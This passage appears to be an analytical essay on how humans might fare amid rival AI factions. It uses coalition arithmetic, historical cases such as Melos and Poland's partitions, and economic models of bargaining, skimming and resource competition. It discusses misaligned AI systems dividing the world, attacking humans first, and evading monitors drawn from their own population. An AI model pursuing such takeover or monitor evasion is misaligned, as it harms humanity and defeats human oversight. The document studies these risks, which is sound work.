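The games between language models did not include a weaker party between the rivals. Most humans would be such a party in a standoff among AI factions that acted for themselves. If a state or company directed a faction, everyone outside that state or company would also be a weaker party. Humans might still gain from the rivalry. Some factions might be aligned, meaning that they want what is good for humans. Others might need humans as allies, or treat them better to keep them from joining a rival.

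### One chance of an aligned AI, or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humans are probably safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned and one system defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of systems survives instead, about 10% of them will be aligned and can defend human interests. Misaligned systems might also accept humans into a coalition, as large states sometimes do with small ones.

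Aligned systems hold an average of 10% of the power in both worlds. The second world has more systems, which only makes the actual share more likely to be close to 10%. Whether that helps humans depends on how much aligned power it takes to protect them. The figures below assume that the factions are equally strong and that each faction's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Factions | Chance of protection if one aligned faction is enough | Chance of protection if aligned factions need a third of the power |
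|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |

If one aligned faction can shelter humans from the others, every extra faction improves humans' chances. If protecting humans takes a third of the power, three factions are best, and ten are much worse than one. Developers who train their systems in similar ways might all succeed or all fail at aligning them, and then the chance that humans are protected would stay near 10% regardless of the number of factions.

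Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that rival systems might fight long wars that neither side can win, and that humans might end up as a "civilian casualty". They concede that a single gamble on one system could be safer if such wars are likely enough.

Suppose a standoff carries a 2% chance each year of a war that wipes humans out. For about 114 years, humans are more likely to be alive under the standoff than after the gamble that gives them a 10% chance of survival. If the yearly risk is 5%, that period shrinks to about 45 years. Humans could use that time to improve their position, but a yearly risk that seems small can still make the standoff a bad bet over a century.

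### When humans tip the balance

If no faction is aligned with humans, humans need something to bargain with. In the simplest coalition model, a group wins if it has more than half of the total power. Suppose two factions have strengths of 5 and 4, and humans, acting together, have a strength of 1. The stronger faction then has exactly half the total and cannot win alone. If humans had a strength of only 0.9, the stronger faction would have more than half and could eliminate everyone else. So humans matter in a contest between two factions only if their strength is at least as large as the gap between the factions' strengths.

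If their strength is above 1, humans could also help the weaker faction win outright, but it could then turn on them. They do better to help hold off the strongest faction without destroying it, as does the power of strength 3 alongside the 6 and the 9.

Now suppose that humans have 6% of all the power and the factions share the other 94%.

| Strengths of the factions | Most even division into two camps | Can humans decide it? |
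|---|---|---|
| 48, 46 | 48 against 46 | Yes |
| 54, 40 | 54 against 40 | No |
| 32, 31, 31 | 62 against 32 | No |
| 25, 24, 23, 22 | 47 against 47 | Yes |
| 19, 19, 19, 19, 18 | 56 against 38 | No |
| 30, 19, 17, 15, 13 | 47 against 47 | Yes |

Four factions with strengths of 25, 24, 23 and 22 can split two against two in three ways, 49 to 45, 48 to 46, or 47 to 47. In each case, the side that humans join wins. With five factions of nearly equal size, any three have at least 56 without human help, and any two have at most 44 even with it, so humans can't change the outcome. If the five factions are unequal, humans can decide several of the possible splits. Human influence therefore depends more on how close the rival coalitions are in strength than on how many factions there are.

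In this model, humans are safest between two unequal factions whose strengths differ by less than the humans' own strength. If two factions each have a strength of 5, even a tiny human contribution tips the balance, but the two can also safely unite against humans, because neither could eliminate the other afterwards. If the strengths are 5 and 4 and humans have 2, the weaker faction has a reason to refuse such a pact, since the stronger one would turn on it next.

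That margin could disappear quickly. If two factions each started with a strength of 5, and one doubled every four months and the other every six, the gap between them would pass 1 in about two and a half months. Humans whose strength stayed at 1 would then no longer be able to change the outcome.

Humans would also have to act together. If two factions had strengths of 5 and 4 and humans had 1, a fifth of the humans' strength would be enough for the stronger faction to win, with 5.2 out of 10. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which uses "AGI" for AI with general abilities, suggests why humans might split. If one group feared that another would use an AI system against it, it might try to ally with that system first.

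### How weak parties have fared among strong ones

The fate of weak states fits this arithmetic fairly well. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, the island of Corcyra had about 120 warships when it asked Athens for an alliance against Corinth in 433 BC. Its envoys argued that Greece had only three major navies, and that Athens could not let the other two combine. Athens agreed to defend the island.

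Melos, a smaller island, wanted to stay neutral between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to make it submit. The Melians offered Athens friendship and expected Sparta to help them if Athens attacked. The Athenians answered that tolerating a neutral island would make them look weak to the islands they already ruled. Sparta sent no help, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Melos had nothing like Corcyra's fleet, which could have changed the balance between the great naval powers.

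Poland had more than twice as many people as Prussia in the 1760s, but little organised strength. In 1717 its parliament, under Russian pressure, had capped the army at 24,000 men. When Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria, Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Prussia and Austria all took land from Poland. The settlement kept the three powers in balance, and Poland lost about 30% of its territory in 1772.

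Poland then sought protection by allying with Prussia in 1790. But when Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and the next year Prussia took part in a second partition. That left Poland with less than a third of its original land, and its neighbours took the rest in 1795. Europe had five great powers throughout, but the other two, Britain and France, did not fight to save Poland.

Poland was in an especially dangerous position. Half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, and Fazal (2008), in *State Death*, finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Two AI factions might see human-held power plants and chip factories in the same way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation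 Question* conjectures, without proof, that one of two misaligned systems might attack humans first to get ahead of the other.

Some buffer states survive because something limits what their neighbours can or want to do. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region alone, although Siam gave up large outlying territories around that time. Since 1945 states have rarely disappeared, a change Fazal links to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. A similar norm would protect humans only if the strongest AI factions had a reason to uphold it.

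During the Cold War, some weaker countries even benefited from the rivalry between the two blocs. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which supplied loans and engineers. India accepted American food and Soviet steelworks, and in the 1960s it received arms from both sides. Twenty-five countries met in Belgrade in 1961 to found the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members joined neither bloc.

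Neither superpower needed Egypt or India to survive, but a weak party can get more than its strength suggests when two rivals treat every gain by one as a loss for the other. Two powers can risk offending their allies, as Washington did over Suez, but they may still make concessions to keep a country out of the other camp.

Other countries became battlefields. When Angola gained independence from Portugal in 1975, three armed movements were competing for power. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one, while the United States and South Africa backed its opponents. The war lasted, with interruptions, until 2002 and killed around half a million people. Egypt and India each had a government that could bargain for the whole country, but in Angola, as in Korea and Vietnam, each superpower could find a local partner. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that two rival AI factions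 would be much more dangerous to humans who were already fighting one another.

### Deals that leave humans out

Humans can play AI factions off against each other only while the factions remain rivals. Two factions that merged or divided the world between them would no longer need human support. Three powers can make such a deal too, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they partitioned Poland.

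Adding factions does not necessarily make it harder to form a majority that excludes humans, because only some of the factions need to agree. Any three of the four factions with strengths of 25, 24, 23 and 22 can ignore humans, as can any three of the five nearly equal ones. There are four possible trios among four factions and ten among five. If each trio had an independent 10% chance of forming a pact, the chance of at least one pact would be 34% with four factions and 65% with five, compared with 10% for the only pact that two factions could make. The chances would not be independent, since the trios share members, and some factions would refuse for fear of being the next victim.

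A deal among the factions could protect humans if one faction were aligned, because that faction could make their protection a condition of joining. If ten equal factions merged and divided their resources in proportion to their strength, a single aligned faction could secure a tenth of everything for purposes that humans value, which might be far more than humans need to live well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10% argument is therefore strongest if the factions bargain. If they fight until one wins, a single aligned faction among ten has little chance of protecting humans.

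### When human help is worth little

AI systems might become so much more powerful than humans that none of this matters. Goldstein limits his analysis of war between AI and humanity to systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to far stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes how human bargaining power could run out. In his model, humans have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them because it would produce less without their labour and supplies, and because they could damage it if relations broke down. The AI will give up at most the sum of these two losses.

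Suppose humans need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them and they could destroy another 5%, it would rather concede anything up to 35% than fight them, so humans can hope to get the 20% they need. If better robots cut the first loss to 10%, and the AI grows until humans can destroy only 1% of its output, it will concede no more than 11%. Humans would then be worse off than before AI, even without a war.

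Competition among AI factions raises the price of human help, but no higher than what that help is worth to a faction. If a faction would lose 30% of its output without human partners, competition between two factions would push the human share up to about 30%, and a third faction could not push it higher. Once the factions no longer needed humans, the price would fall to zero however many factions were bidding. A third faction is still useful as insurance, because two factions may bargain as one if they are copies of the same model or run by the same developer.

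Competition among humans reduces what they can get from the factions. If several countries could supply the same component, the factions could play them off against one another until each country got no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. A few countries or companies that controlled the supply of advanced chips might benefit from a standoff, while everyone else depended on their goodwill.

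Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He considers AI systems too strong for humans to punish, each able to take from humans only in its own area. A system can take everything at once or "skim", taking little enough that humans stay and keep producing. If it takes everything, humans move what they can to a rival's area.

Suppose that taking everything brings the system 10 units this year but only 2 in each later year, while skimming brings 6 every year. Skimming is then at least as good if the system values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects most systems to be this patient, because software has no natural lifespan. Humans would still lose something every year and would much prefer honest trade.

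This protection fails if the systems collude, if one dominates the rest, or if humans have nowhere to flee, which might happen if AI factions had no territories of their own and operated everywhere at once. Thompson expects even a monopolist, if patient, to leave humans enough to keep working, as a sensible autocrat would.

He is less optimistic about a system that gets only one chance to take from humans, which might happen if there were many AI systems and none had a secure hold on what humans owned. Humans could then protect themselves by producing only enough to live on until a system paid them in advance. On this argument, a few rivals, each with a settled area, would treat humans better than many rivals that kept raiding one another's areas.

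All of these incentives require humans to produce something that AI systems want. Thompson thinks they would, because an AI with better uses for its computing power might leave ordinary work to people even if it could do that work itself. Mohseni objects that human work must also be worth more than the resources needed to keep people as well off as before. He compares humans with American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from over 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960 as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition among millions of farmers did not protect the animals once tractors were the better buy.

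### Losing ground without a war

AI factions could also harm humans by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Rivalry would make this more likely, because a faction that left resources to humans would fall behind one that did not. Suppose two equal factions each control 50 units of electricity and leave 10 of them to humans. If one stops doing so, it has 50 units against its rival's 40, the same ratio as the factions with strengths of 5 and 4. The rival must then take back its 10 units or risk defeat.

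With two factions, each can see who broke the arrangement and can threaten to do the same. With many, a single greedy faction can force the others to follow, and each may hope that another will provide for humans. Mohseni finds this even among AI systems that all care about humans to some degree, because each would prefer that another give up the resources. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, one insufficiently aligned system with any resources is enough to eventually reduce the human share until people are no better off than before AI.

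The same pressure could change the factions. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. In Mohseni's model, misaligned versions of an AI spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned versions give to humans.

Suppose aligned versions leave 20% of their resources to humans. If monitors catch 60% of misaligned versions and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 30%, which is more than aligned versions give up, so misaligned versions die out. If the monitors catch only 30%, the penalty is 15%, and misaligned versions take over. If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they become less reliable as misaligned versions spread. In the example with the 30% penalty, misaligned versions would take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

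*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that alignment can disappear once AI systems can sustain their growth without human help. In that model, some alignment may not be enough for humans to survive. While AI still depends on people, a shrinking human population reduces the harm AI does, because it weakens AI growth and leaves AI more vulnerable to shocks.

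Two factions could protect a reserve for humans, such as a fixed share of farmland and electricity, more easily than many factions could, because each would have only one rival to check. But if humans had nothing left to offer, neither faction would have a reason to agree to a reserve unless one of them was aligned. An aligned faction in a balanced pair would hold about half the power, enough to insist on the reserve, which it could not do as one of ten. However, in the thought experiment where each faction has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of two is aligned is only 19%.
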